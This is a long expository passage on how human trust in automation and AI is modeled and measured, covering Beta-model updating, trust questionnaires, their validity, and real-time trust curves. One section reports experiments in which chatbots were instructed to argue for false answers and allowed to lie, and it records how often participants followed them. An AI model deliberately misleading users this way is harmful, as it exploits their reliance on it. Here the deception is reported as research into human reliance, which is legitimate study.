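Suppose a new user starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so her trust is 6/10, or 0.60. Her success weight is 1 and her failure weight is 3. Ten successes raise α to 16, and trust rises to 16/20, or 0.80. One failure then raises β from 4 to 7, and trust falls to 16/23, or about 0.70. It takes twelve more successes to bring trust back to 0.80, or 28/35.

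Each success or failure changes her trust less as the number of tasks she has seen grows. Her first success raised trust by 3.6 points out of 100, and her tenth by only 1.1. A failure at the beginning would have lowered it by 14 points. The failure after ten successes lowered it by 10, and another at the end of the sequence would lower it by 6. The sum α + β therefore measures how much evidence her trust is based on. A defender of trust as an attitude could use this sum as the second number to distinguish a user who has seen 5 tasks from one who has seen 50.

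The order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. The user in the example saw 22 successes and one failure. If the failure had come first, her trust would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.46 and then climbed to 0.80. If it had come last, her trust would have reached 0.875 and then dropped to 0.80. Either way, α ends at 28 and β at 7, because the order of addition doesn't change a sum.

Real people may not ignore the order of a machine's successes and failures. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid for odd circles alongside software helpers that reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the ones they found. They conclude that this order affected people's trust, and suggest that recent events may weigh more. Whether people *should* ignore order depends on the machine. Guo and Yang assume that its ability never changes, in which case an old failure is as informative as a new one.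 But if engineers have updated the software in between, a failure yesterday is more informative than one last year. A modeler could allow for this by shrinking the old counts a little after each trial.

The model also predicts where trust will settle if the machine's reliability stays constant. For a machine that succeeds a fraction r of the time, the limit is:

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

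If successes and failures have equal weight, the limit is r, so trust ends up matching reliability. If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, a user's trust in a machine that is right 80 percent of the time settles at 0.57, well below its success rate, and more experience would not close the gap. The 80 percent group in the picture experiment finished at 73.8. That would fit a failure weight of about 1.4 if their trust had settled and they marked the line to show the aid's chance of success, but they may instead have marked how much they trusted it.

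Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking camera images for threats, with help from automatic warnings. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers gave the model each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and it predicted the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for another model, Optimo. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because the researchers removed behavioral information that Optimo normally uses, such as when people intervened. The model weighted failures more heavily than successes for most participants, which is better evidence of a negativity bias than the size of the drops alone.

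### Is a running count what Hoffman means by trusting?

The Beta model covers the first of Hoffman's three claims, that trust changes over time, with a formula that can be tested and found wrong. It can also cover the second, that trust differs by task, if researchers keep a separate count for each task. Maria, the pharmacist in the earlier example, would have one pair of α and β values for adults' drug combinations and another for children's doses.

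But the Beta model's counts leave out what Maria learned when she traced the baby's wrong dose to a mix-up of units. She then knew that the failure applied only to charts with unconfirmed units, so she could trust the system's doses on other charts the same afternoon. In the Beta model, her trust could only have recovered slowly, one success at a time. A modeler could start a new count for charts with confirmed units, but only after Maria had worked out that units mattered, because the formula updates trust within categories that people have already identified.

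This is a good argument for Hoffman's view that trusting involves exploration, though it comes from an invented example. The picture experiment couldn't have tested it. The aid gave only "left" or "right", without a reason, and participants couldn't probe it between trials. If its errors followed a pattern, nothing on the screen would have helped them find it. A single number may describe trust well in experiments like this because there is little else for participants to learn. A fairer test would use a machine that fails under conditions people can discover. If two people saw the same successes and failures but only one found the cause, and they then relied on the machine differently, a count of those successes and failures would leave out something important.

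### How distrust can get stuck

Trust changes by degrees, but reliance is often a choice between using a machine and not using it. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models this choice as a series of decisions in which the operator's preference for automatic or manual control changes over time. In decision field theory, a psychological account of choice, a person acts only when a preference has built up past a threshold. The operator in the earlier example crossed such a threshold when she stopped using her controller. She could see how it performed only while using it, so she could not see that engineers had repaired it.

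In the Beta model, one more failure can be enough to lead someone into this trap. Suppose the user from the worked example uses the machine whenever her trust is above 0.65. Just after the first failure, α = 16 and β = 7, so her trust is 0.70 and she keeps using it. A second failure raises β to 10, which lowers her trust to 16/26, or 0.62, and she switches to manual control.

Three successes would now be enough for her to use the machine again, since 19/29 is just above 0.65. But she won't see any, because the machine is off. Another user who by chance had seen one fewer failure would still be using the same machine and would trust it more each day, so the difference in their reliance would last.

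Too little trust is usually harder to correct than too much. People who trust a machine too much keep using it, so they can see it fail and adjust their trust. People who trust it too little stop using it and lose the chance to learn that it is more reliable than they thought. Overtrust can also last if a failure is hidden, as it was on the *Royal Majesty*.

Designers can avoid the trap by letting people see what the machine would have done. In the picture experiment, the aid gave its recommendation on every trial, whether or not people followed it. There is also some evidence that people will look when they can, since Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Distrust seems to stop people from learning only where they have to rely on the machine to see how it performs.

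### Confident and skeptical people

People differ widely in how their trust changes, and average curves hide this. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. Bayesian decision makers adjusted their trust much as the Beta model predicts, oscillators' trust swung up and down, and disbelievers reported low trust almost throughout. Four people reported trust near the bottom of the scale in nearly every trial. A few more successes would make little difference to such people's trust, or at least to the trust they report.

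In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), Liu, Akash and colleagues found a simpler division. Their participants watched a recorded drive by a self-driving car through ten intersections, rated their trust after each one, and pressed the space bar whenever they wanted to take over. The car braked smoothly from more than 60 meters away at some intersections and braked hard at less than 25 meters at others. The researchers analyzed 138 people who had seen the car brake hard early enough in the drive to show how their trust changed afterward.

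A clustering program divided these people into 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" participants. The skeptical ones started with less trust, lost it faster after bad braking, and had less during the recovery. Fitting a separate trust model to each group gave about 30 percent less error than fitting one model to everybody. Splitting people by age, gender or driving style improved the predictions by 11 percent at most, and sometimes made them worse.

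The two groups are a useful summary, but people may not divide naturally into two kinds. The program would have found clusters even if people ranged smoothly from very trusting to very skeptical. Still, the differences between people count against any fixed rule for how much trust a machine loses when it fails. They also resemble the individual biases in Lee's dissertation, which matched operators' general attitudes toward automation.

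Across all 138 people, the first episode of bad braking lowered trust more than later ones did, and trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown. The Beta model shows both patterns. In the worked example, the first success raised trust by 3.6 points, while the first success after the failure raised it by only 1.3.

### Learning which chatbot to follow

In all of these experiments people could tell how the machine had done. They learned whether their answer in the picture test was right, and they could see the car brake. People who ask a chatbot for advice often have no such check, because they usually don't know the answer themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments on this situation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

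Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer, true or false, and allowed to lie. The first four conversations gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows the percentage of people who then switched.

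| Experiment | Adviser | Did people learn the right answers? | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times out of 4 | Right 0 times out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
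| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four conversations, the share of people the chatbot persuaded when it disagreed with them rose from 80 to 95 percent if it was always right and fell from 56 to 35 percent if it was always wrong. Participants had been very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21 percent. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent of people this unsure would switch answers by chance. Participants knew that the always-wrong chatbot had made four errors, which was a reason to choose whichever of the two answers it argued against. It still persuaded 61 percent of them.

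The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never learned the right answers, and the effect of the track record disappeared. A chatbot that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89 percent of people, and one that had been right all four times persuaded 90 percent.

The researchers ran these two experiments at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed. In a third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students to learn the answers to the earlier questions or not. They also made it much harder for the chatbot to persuade people on the last question. Each participant had already answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and the chatbot always argued for a false answer. Among students who had learned the earlier answers, 67 percent gave up their correct answer when the chatbot had always been right before, compared with 21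 percent when it had always been wrong. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the chatbot's answer instead of having a conversation. The hints persuaded far fewer people, but the track record had a similar effect on those who learned the answers, with 25 percent following a hint from a source that had always been right and 6 percent following one from a source that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues think people may simply have learned how good a clue the adviser's answer was. On this reading, conversation makes advice more persuasive, but people can judge a source's record without building rapport with it.

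The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer model, with human advisers recruited online, and analyzed the decisions of 263 people. Everyone learned the right answers. The chatbot persuaded 90 percent of people when it had a perfect record and 55 percent when its record was mixed. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, not a clear difference. One possible reason is that the human advisers often argued badly for correct answers. They made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they defended the truth, compared with about 5 percent for the chatbot. *The dynamics of trust*, an older paper on simulated process control, describes a similar contrast. People's trust influenced which tasks they handed over to automation and, less strongly, to human partners.

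Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and "is lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, the chatbot won 83 percent of its disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, and 90 percent at the end of a perfect run, which was not a significant increase. But the chatbot was arguing for the truth in most of those first disagreements and in only half of the last ones. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a perfect record raised the chatbot's share of wins from 74 to 90 percent. They hadn't planned this test, and another way of running it gave a weaker result, but it suggests that people can also gain trust in a chatbot, though they start with so much that they have little room to gain more. In the Beta model, anyone who starts with α much larger than β also has little room to gain trust.

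The finding about feedback is stronger, because it held up when the researchers assigned people at random. It also means that exploring a system does little for trusting when people can't check the results. Maria learned about her system by checking its verdicts against reference books and her own arithmetic. Without them, she could have entered made-up prescriptions all day and learned very little. A user who delegates hours of work to an AI agent may likewise see the finished product without being able to tell whether it is right.

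The experiments have limits. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, talked with the adviser only five times, and either learned the truth for certain or learned nothing. Most real feedback is somewhere in between. When a recipe turns out badly, for example, there may be several possible reasons. A chatbot instructed to mislead may also be more convincing than one that is wrong by accident.

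### Did people's ratings match what they did?

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser from 1 to 7 on several questions, including how likely they were to follow its advice in a real situation. When they had learned the right answers, their ratings broadly matched their behavior. In the first experiment, the always-right chatbot scored 4.1, the half-right one 3.9 and the always-wrong one 2.5.

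People's ratings only loosely matched their behavior, though. They gave the always-wrong chatbot a low score, but 61 percent of them had just followed its advice. Jones and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Participants had also been nearly guessing on that question, so some may have followed advice they distrusted because they trusted their own answer even less. Timing could also explain part of the gap. People rated the chatbot after learning whether its last piece of advice was right, so those who had followed wrong advice had a new reason to rate it lower.

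Timing can't explain the results of the second experiment, where participants never learned the answers. They estimated that the always-right chatbot had made fewer errors than the other two, with a rating of 3.0 against 4.0 for each of the others, but this made no difference to how often they followed the advice.

The third experiment shows a similar gap within people's behavior. In the first four conversations, participants who never learned the answers accepted 81 percent of the chatbot's true claims when it disagreed with them, but only 48 percent of its false ones. They were fairly good at rejecting false claims on questions they felt sure about. Yet those who had spent four conversations with an always-wrong chatbot were no less likely to follow it in the fifth. They seem to have rejected particular claims without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

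## What does a trust questionnaire given once miss?

In the chatbot experiments, participants rated their adviser once, after the last conversation. Much research on trust in AI works this way. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications in the field measure trust with questionnaires. Researchers usually give these questionnaires, also called trust scales, after participants have finished all their tasks. This makes them snapshot measures, which record trust at a single moment.

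### Two trust scales

The most widely used trust scale is the 12-item questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who based its statements on groups of words that people connect with trust in machines. The first five items measure distrust. They describe a machine that deceives, behaves in an underhanded way or causes harm, and a user who is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven measure trust, and cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, familiarity and trust itself. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

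To get a single score, some researchers reverse the unfavorable ratings by subtracting each one from 8, then average all 12 ratings. Someone who gives every favorable statement a 6 and every unfavorable one a 2 gets a trust score of 6. Other researchers skip the reversal and report two averages, which for the same person would be 6 for trust and 2 for distrust. Both methods are common, so two papers can report scores from the same scale that mean different things. The order of the statements may also matter, because reading about deception and harm first could affect later answers. If so, scores from a shuffled version would not be comparable with scores from the original.

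Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) offer a shorter scale of eight statements in *Measures for explainable AI*. People rate each statement from 5 ("I agree strongly") to 1 ("I disagree strongly"). The researchers adapted most of the statements from a scale for drivers learning to use cruise control. They took the only unfavorable statement, "I am wary of the [tool]", from the Jian scale, and two other statements from scales for robots and for decision aids.

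Some of the eight statements are not good signs of trust. One is about the tool's speed. Another is about counting on the tool to be correct all the time, and a user who knows an imperfect tool well should disagree and lose points. The paper also describes the scale as measuring users' trust in a machine's explanations, but every statement is about the tool itself.

### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its makers want to measure. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is reliable but not valid.

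Most makers of trust scales check reliability by seeing whether people answer the items consistently with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form it is:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. If r is .55, a 12-item scale has an alpha of .94 and a three-item scale has an alpha of .79, so a long questionnaire looks more reliable than a short one with equally good items. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above .8 for an established scale, but below .95 or even .9, because a very high value suggests that the items repeat one another. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the eight-item scale reached .95, and six of the seven favorable Jian items together reached .96.

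Researchers can also test a questionnaire by checking whether people give the same answers on two occasions. This works for a stable trait, such as a general tendency to trust machines, but it works badly for trust in one machine, because a person who has watched it fail in the meantime ought to answer differently. Low agreement between the two sets of answers could mean a poor questionnaire or a real change in trust.

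Validity is harder to establish. One sign of validity is that scores go up when the machine is better. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 270 people in the United States to read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans, or a medical diagnosis app. The system did well in half the stories and badly in the other half. Average scores on the Jian scale were between 4.55 and 5.03 for the systems that did well, and between 2.66 and 3.38 for those that did badly. A second study of 270 people varied the system's honesty instead of its performance, and the gaps in scores were about as large or larger.

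A valid trust score should also correlate with related traits and not with unrelated ones. McGrath and colleagues expected it to rise with people's general tendency to trust machines and with their tendency to trust other people. When the system had performed well, the score's correlation with the tendency to trust machines was between .41 and .67, but its correlation with the tendency to trust people was too weak to distinguish from chance. This arguably supports the scale's validity more than the predicted result would have.

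Hoffman's team recommended the eight-item scale without first running tests like these on it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, they inferred that it was reliable and assumed it was valid, because its items resembled those of scales other researchers had tested. Scharowski and colleagues object that good items from different scales do not necessarily make a good scale. They cite a first test in 2023, in which Perrig, Scharowski and Florian Brühlmann had to remove some items before either scale worked well. That test covered only one AI system, which valued real estate and never failed.

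The eight-item scale did better with the people who watched videos of self-driving cars and chatbots. Its items seemed to measure one thing, with a fit of .986, compared with .887 for the Jian scale when treated as a single scale. The comparison is not quite fair, because only one of the newer scale's eight statements was unfavorable, which left little chance of finding a separate factor for distrust.

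Two items in the Jian scale were problematic. The familiarity item had little relation to the other items, which makes sense because a person can be very familiar with a machine that keeps breaking down. Hoffman's team had already called it irrelevant for their purposes. The wariness item was related about equally to trust and distrust in both Scharowski and colleagues' data and McGrath and colleagues' first study. It was the only Jian item that Hoffman's team borrowed.

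### Why publish a static scale?

Hoffman's team wrote in 2018 that none of the scales they had reviewed treated trust as a process. In *Measures for explainable AI*, they extend this criticism to their own scale. They write that all these scales treat trust as "a static quality or target state", and that researchers have typically measured it once, at the end.

This is a serious admission by the team's own standards. *Metrics for Explainable AI* explains construct validity partly as how well an instrument captures "the different facets of a construct". If change over time is a facet of trust, a scale filled in once misses it, even if the items correlate well. The team also says any measure of trust must be sensitive to mistrust as it emerges. Yet a person who strongly agrees with the seven favorable statements but is also strongly wary would still score 4.5 out of 5.

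Hoffman and his co-authors had a practical reason to offer a scale anyway. The US defense research agency DARPA was paying several teams to build explainable AI, and someone had to find a way to tell whether the explanations helped. The trust scale was part of a set that also measured users' satisfaction, curiosity, understanding and performance, and some of the DARPA teams adopted measures from it. Hoffman and his co-authors say that they do not consider any of the measures final, and that researchers should do more with a questionnaire than collect numbers. If a user reports being surprised by the AI, for example, the researcher should ask what the user had expected.

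They also suggest giving the scale, or a few of its items, several times during the work. A static scale can follow a process when it is used repeatedly, as when nurses take a patient's temperature every four hours. *Metrics for Explainable AI* adds that users should have considerable experience with the system before they fill in the full scale, since a newcomer can't say much about its reliability.

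### Two bookkeepers with the same score

Nadia and Owen are hypothetical bookkeepers whose firm gives them an AI system that sorts expenses. Nadia likes it immediately and accepts its work for three weeks without checking. In the fourth week she finds a batch of foreign invoices under the wrong tax code, and she no longer knows what else might be wrong. Owen expects the system to be useless and checks every entry. By the fourth week he has learned that it is nearly perfect on domestic receipts and poor on foreign invoices.

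Nadia and Owen fill in the eight-item scale only once, at the end of the month. In the first week, Nadia would have scored 4.5 and Owen 2.5.

| Statement, in brief | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that it works well | 3 | 4 |
| Finds its outputs predictable | 2 | 5 |
| Counts on it to be always correct | 3 | 1 |
| Feels safe relying on its answers | 3 | 3 |
| Finds it quick | 5 | 5 |
| Wary of it (both answered 4, which reverses to 2) | 2 | 2 |
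| Thinks it beats a novice | 5 | 4 |
| Likes using it for decisions | 5 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

Their scores are the same, but Nadia's trust is falling and Owen's is rising. She may soon switch the system off, and he may soon stop checking the receipts. Measuring the whole office twice might not reveal this either. Their average score was also 3.5 in the first week, so a manager who compared only averages would conclude that nothing had changed.

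Even if the past matters only when it affects what people do next, Nadia and Owen would still differ in the Beta model, where the order of events makes no difference, because he has checked hundreds of entries and she has checked very few. A researcher could learn some of this at the end of the month by asking how many entries each had checked. People's memories of how their trust developed are probably less dependable.

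The score also doesn't show that Owen trusts the system with receipts but not with foreign invoices. This is easier to fix, because the scale's statements have a blank for the name of the tool. A researcher could fill it with "the system's handling of foreign invoices" and give the scale once for each task. That would take more of people's time, and the researcher would have to know which tasks to ask about, when even Nadia could not have said in the third week that foreign invoices were a problem.

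A single score can also hide mistrust. Suppose two people fill in the Jian scale. The first has barely used the machine and circles 4 for everything, so his score is 4. The second gives all seven favorable statements a 5, three of the unfavorable ones a 5, and the other two a 6. Once the unfavorable answers are reverse-scored, her score is also 4. Scharowski and colleagues warn that the same middling score can come from real distrust or from ignorance. Reporting separate averages for trust and distrust solves this problem. His are both 4, while hers are 5 for trust and 5.4 for distrust.

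Finally, people can give the same rating for different reasons. In one of McGrath and colleagues' stories, the phone-plan assistant recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. In another, it put sponsored plans at the top of the list without telling the customer. The average trust scores were 3.38 and 2.83. A designer who saw a score of about 3 could not tell whether to improve the recommendations or to stop hiding the sponsorship. In Scharowski and colleagues' videos, the failing chatbot and the failing car got almost identical trust scores, 2.00 and 2.06, but viewers rated the risk at 46 out of 100 in the chatbot video and 89 in the car video.

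Researchers could ask people to explain their answers. When Hoffman's team surveyed trust scales for *Metrics for Explainable AI*, they found only one with space for a written reply, and it had two questions. So a better questionnaire could capture differences between tasks, mistrust and people's reasons in one sitting. Researchers would need to question people again only to learn how their trust changed over time.

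### Are trust and distrust one dimension or two?

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the low end of trust because they found correlations of −.95 and −.96 between the two. Later researchers have mostly found two factors. McGrath and colleagues found two in each of their first two studies, and they cite a 2008 study of automation by Randall Spain and colleagues that also found two. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −.70. Jian and colleagues had built their scale from words about trust, which can be near-perfect opposites even when people's feelings about a machine are not.

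The −.70 correlation probably overstates how closely trust and distrust are related for any one machine. It combines people who saw a good system with people who saw a bad one, and nearly everyone could tell the difference, which alone pushes trust and distrust in opposite directions. A rough calculation from the study's published averages and standard deviations suggests a correlation nearer −.5 among people who watched the same video. If so, differences in their trust in the AI would account for only about a fifth of the variation in their distrust.

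Across whole groups, however, average trust and distrust changed by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. When the chatbot failed, trust was 2.57 points lower than when it worked, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. A researcher asking which system people trusted more would have learned almost nothing extra from the distrust score. The score is probably more useful for understanding individuals, such as someone who rates a machine high on both trust and distrust.

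The split could still come from the wording of the items. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires about software usability and website appearance have produced similar splits between favorable and unfavorable items, and that researchers in those fields have argued against treating them as separate dimensions. They answer that there are good theoretical grounds for separating trust from distrust. That may be right, but then factor analysis can't settle the question on its own. A better test would word some distrust items favorably, such as "It is wise to double-check this system," and some trust items unfavorably, such as "This system never misleads me." If the items still split into trust and distrust, wording would be a much weaker explanation.

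Scharowski and colleagues also describe a user who lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks its scientific references, which they call high trust combined with high distrust. Like the forecaster who thinks of temperature and then of fog, this user may just trust the machine more for one task (writing poems) than for another (citing references).

Two papers from 2025 also treat distrust as separate from trust, but neither gives strong evidence for the distinction. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a new scale with four dimensions: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. People who were more trusting of outsiders also scored higher on affective and competence trust, but perceived risk was unrelated to trust in outsiders. The paper takes this as a sign that trust and distrust are distinct. But people can perceive a risk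 without distrusting. A patient can think an operation is dangerous and still trust the surgeon completely, and Lee and See's definition of trust requires that the person could be harmed.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) analyzes discussions on Reddit. Four people read 100 posts and reduced a list of 37 candidate dimensions to six for trust and seven for distrust. Six of the distrust dimensions, such as unreliability and incompetence, are opposites of the six for trust, though the paper calls distrust "qualitatively distinct". Deception is the only distrust dimension without a counterpart of its own.

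Researchers who use the Jian scale can report their results without settling whether it measures one factor or two. Participants answer all 12 items in either case, so researchers can calculate a second average without collecting more data. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using the single score. McGrath and colleagues found two factors but still averaged all 12 items, which did little harm because they were comparing good systems with bad ones.

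### When is one measurement enough?

A questionnaire given once is cheap. Scharowski and colleagues paid each participant £1.50 for about 11 minutes, so 1,500 people cost them roughly £2,250 before fees. Following that many people through a month of work would be beyond most research budgets. Questioning people partway through a task also interrupts them and may change how they deal with the machine. McGrath and colleagues give this as the reason researchers typically use the Jian scale only at the end of a task or a block of trials.

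One measurement is often enough to compare two systems, or two versions of one. If researchers assign people to the versions at random and give everyone the same amount of practice, the groups should start with similar shares of people like Nadia and Owen and differ only in how the versions affected them. A clear difference in final scores then shows that the design affected trust, at least up to that point. The good and bad systems in the stories and videos were very different, so those studies don't show how small a difference a scale can detect. But in the picture experiment, people's final ratings alone distinguished between aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time.

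A single questionnaire also suits questions about first impressions. A hospital may want to know what its nurses expect of a new system before they use it, or a company may want to know whether a label on the box changes what customers expect. These people have no history with the machine for the questionnaire to miss, though they bring experience of other machines.

Trust questionnaires can predict what people say they will do. McGrath and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the system in a story they had read. Jian scores, together with age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust and which story people had read, accounted for between 70 and 88 percent of the variation in their answers. Those figures probably overstate how well the questionnaire predicts behavior. People answered both sets of questions within minutes of each other, about a system they had only read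 about, and the chatbot experiments showed that people's ratings can differ greatly from their behavior.

Questionnaires are also useful in principle for comparing trust across many studies, but researchers have made this difficult. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found 30 scales for trust in technology, as well as many single questions. Scharowski and colleagues report an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow. Razin and Feigh, who compared the best-tested questionnaires, are more hopeful. They argue that the scales capture parts of one underlying model of trust, and that measuring only one or two parts can be reasonable if they fit the situation.

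A trust scale alone cannot show whether trust is justified. A score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular level of machine accuracy, so researchers also need to know how well the machine performs and on which tasks.

McGrath and colleagues also shortened the Jian scale to three statements, about confidence, reliability and being able to trust the system, so that it could be used during the work. In a third study, of 182 people, a bad phone-plan assistant averaged 2.66 on the short scale and a good one averaged 5.22, a wider gap than on the full scale (3.45 and 5.05). A fourth study, of 180 people, varied the assistant's honesty, and both versions again distinguished the good assistant from the bad one.

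The short scale's alpha was .97. With three items, that implies an average correlation between items of about .92, so people were answering nearly the same question three times. All three statements are favorable, and none is about integrity. A researcher who gives them after every task can track changes in trust, but has no separate measure of distrust.

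## How can trusting be measured over time?

Researchers can follow trust as it changes by questioning people repeatedly, recording what they do with a machine, or interviewing them about particular events. Repeated questioning soon requires many answers. Someone who filled in the full 12-item Jian scale after each of 40 tasks would give 480. Three statements per task would reduce this to 120, and a single question to 40.

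### A rating after every task

Yang and colleagues used a single question in their picture experiment. Participants gave no rating before the first trial, so each person's 40 ratings yielded 39 changes in trust, or 2,925 across all 75 people. The researchers could match each change to a particular success or failure, which they could not have done with a questionnaire at the end.

People may remember their last mark and move only a little from it, which would make their trust look steadier than it is. They also gave each rating just after learning whether they had got the trial right, so their ratings may partly reflect disappointment. The method also requires work that comes in short, separate trials, and a programmer who spends an afternoon with an AI agent has no such stopping points.

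### Questions between blocks of work

Researchers can interrupt people less by asking for trust ratings less often. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues collected only five ratings from each person while an automated system succeeded about 20 times and failed once or twice. Five ratings were enough to show a sharp drop in trust after the failures. But with several tasks between ratings, trust can fall and recover without researchers detecting it.

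Researchers can ask more questions when measurements are further apart. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) describes a nine-item scale designed for repeated use and tested in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Researchers give a companion scale only once, at the start, to measure people's general tendency to trust machines.

In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) had 15 participants spend 60 to 90 minutes with AutoCoder, a program that labels passages of an interview transcript and learns from the user's corrections. At regular intervals, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to help with the remaining passages. They also thought aloud as they worked. Only some of them saw explanations of the program's labels.

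Trust rose and then fell back to its starting level among people who saw explanations, while it declined among the others. The difference in overall trust was not statistically significant, and Holliday and colleagues point out that a final questionnaire alone could have led them to conclude that explanations had no effect. With so few participants, that conclusion might be right. The paper follows only two people from each group in detail, chosen because their comments were the most illuminating.

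The comments are the best argument for the method. One man trusted the program less because it "started to go a little bit wrong", and another because "I don't know how it's doing it." Both men's ratings fell, but a designer would need to do different things to regain their trust.

### The area under the trust curve

Some researchers ask people to report their trust throughout a task. In a series of experiments that Lewis and colleagues describe, people guided a robot through a course of boxes. Each box had a QR code for the robot and a label, such as "turn right", that the operator could read through the robot's camera. Sometimes the robot seemed to misread a code, and operators could switch to steering it themselves. In the later experiments, operators pressed buttons during the run to report that their trust had gone up or down.

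Adding up such reports gives a trust curve, which researchers can summarize by the area under it. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes this measure as binary trust reports integrated over time. If each level of trust lasts until the next report, the area can be found by multiplying each level by the minutes it lasted and adding the results. Dividing the area by the length of the run gives the person's average trust.

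Suppose three people each operate a robot for ten minutes and report their trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Ines's robot never fails, Tom's fails early, and Lena's fails late.

| Operator | Minutes 0–2 | Minutes 2–6 | Minutes 6–10 | Area | Average | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70 | 70 | 70 | 140 + 280 + 280 = 700 | 70 | 70 |
| Tom | 70 | 30 | 70 | 140 + 120 + 280 = 540 | 54 | 70 |
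| Lena | 70 | 70 | 30 | 140 + 280 + 120 = 540 | 54 | 30 |

Ines and Tom finish with the same rating, so a questionnaire at the end would miss Tom's four bad minutes. The area under the curve includes those minutes, but it is the same for Tom, who has regained his trust, as for Lena, who has just lost hers. It would also be the same for someone whose trust stayed at 54 throughout. The area and the final rating together distinguish Ines, Tom and Lena, and researchers who have the whole curve can simply publish it.

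Cases like Tom's occur in practice. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) found that measuring trust after the run hid the trust people had lost when the robot became unreliable early on. Yanco, a member of the team, reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that early failures affected real-time trust differently from middle or late ones. In a previous experiment, which surveyed people only after the run, trust had seemed to decline most when the robot failed in the middle or near the end.

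Whether the final survey is wrong depends on what it is meant to measure. If Tom's trust really has recovered, 70 correctly describes how much he trusts the robot now but summarizes the run poorly. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, concluded that the average area captures "trust of entirety" better than a rating given after the experiment. They had defined that term to cover the person's whole experience, which gave the area an obvious advantage.

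Button presses record changes in trust, so researchers also need a starting level. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) measured it with a 14-question scale that people filled in before each session. The 51 participants then supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors, and did subtractions in a chat box when they had time. Each report raised the recorded trust by 5 points, lowered it by 5 or left it unchanged. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused. A person whose trust suddenly fell from 80 to 40 would have had to report eight decreases, so the recorded curve could lag behind the person's actual trust.

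*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes a less intrusive method. People watched a simulated robot pick up and place objects, and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. The timing of each rating was informative because an event just before it had probably prompted it. Periods without ratings are harder to interpret, since someone who doesn't touch the slider for ten minutes may have steady trust or may have forgotten about the slider.

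### Logs of checking and overriding

Software can record every time users check, correct or switch off a machine, without interrupting them. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in a robot's reliability changed how often and when people switched between its autonomy modes. People's trust was also more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This fits Hoffman's view that using a machine is part of trusting it, although the actions could as easily result from trust as cause it.

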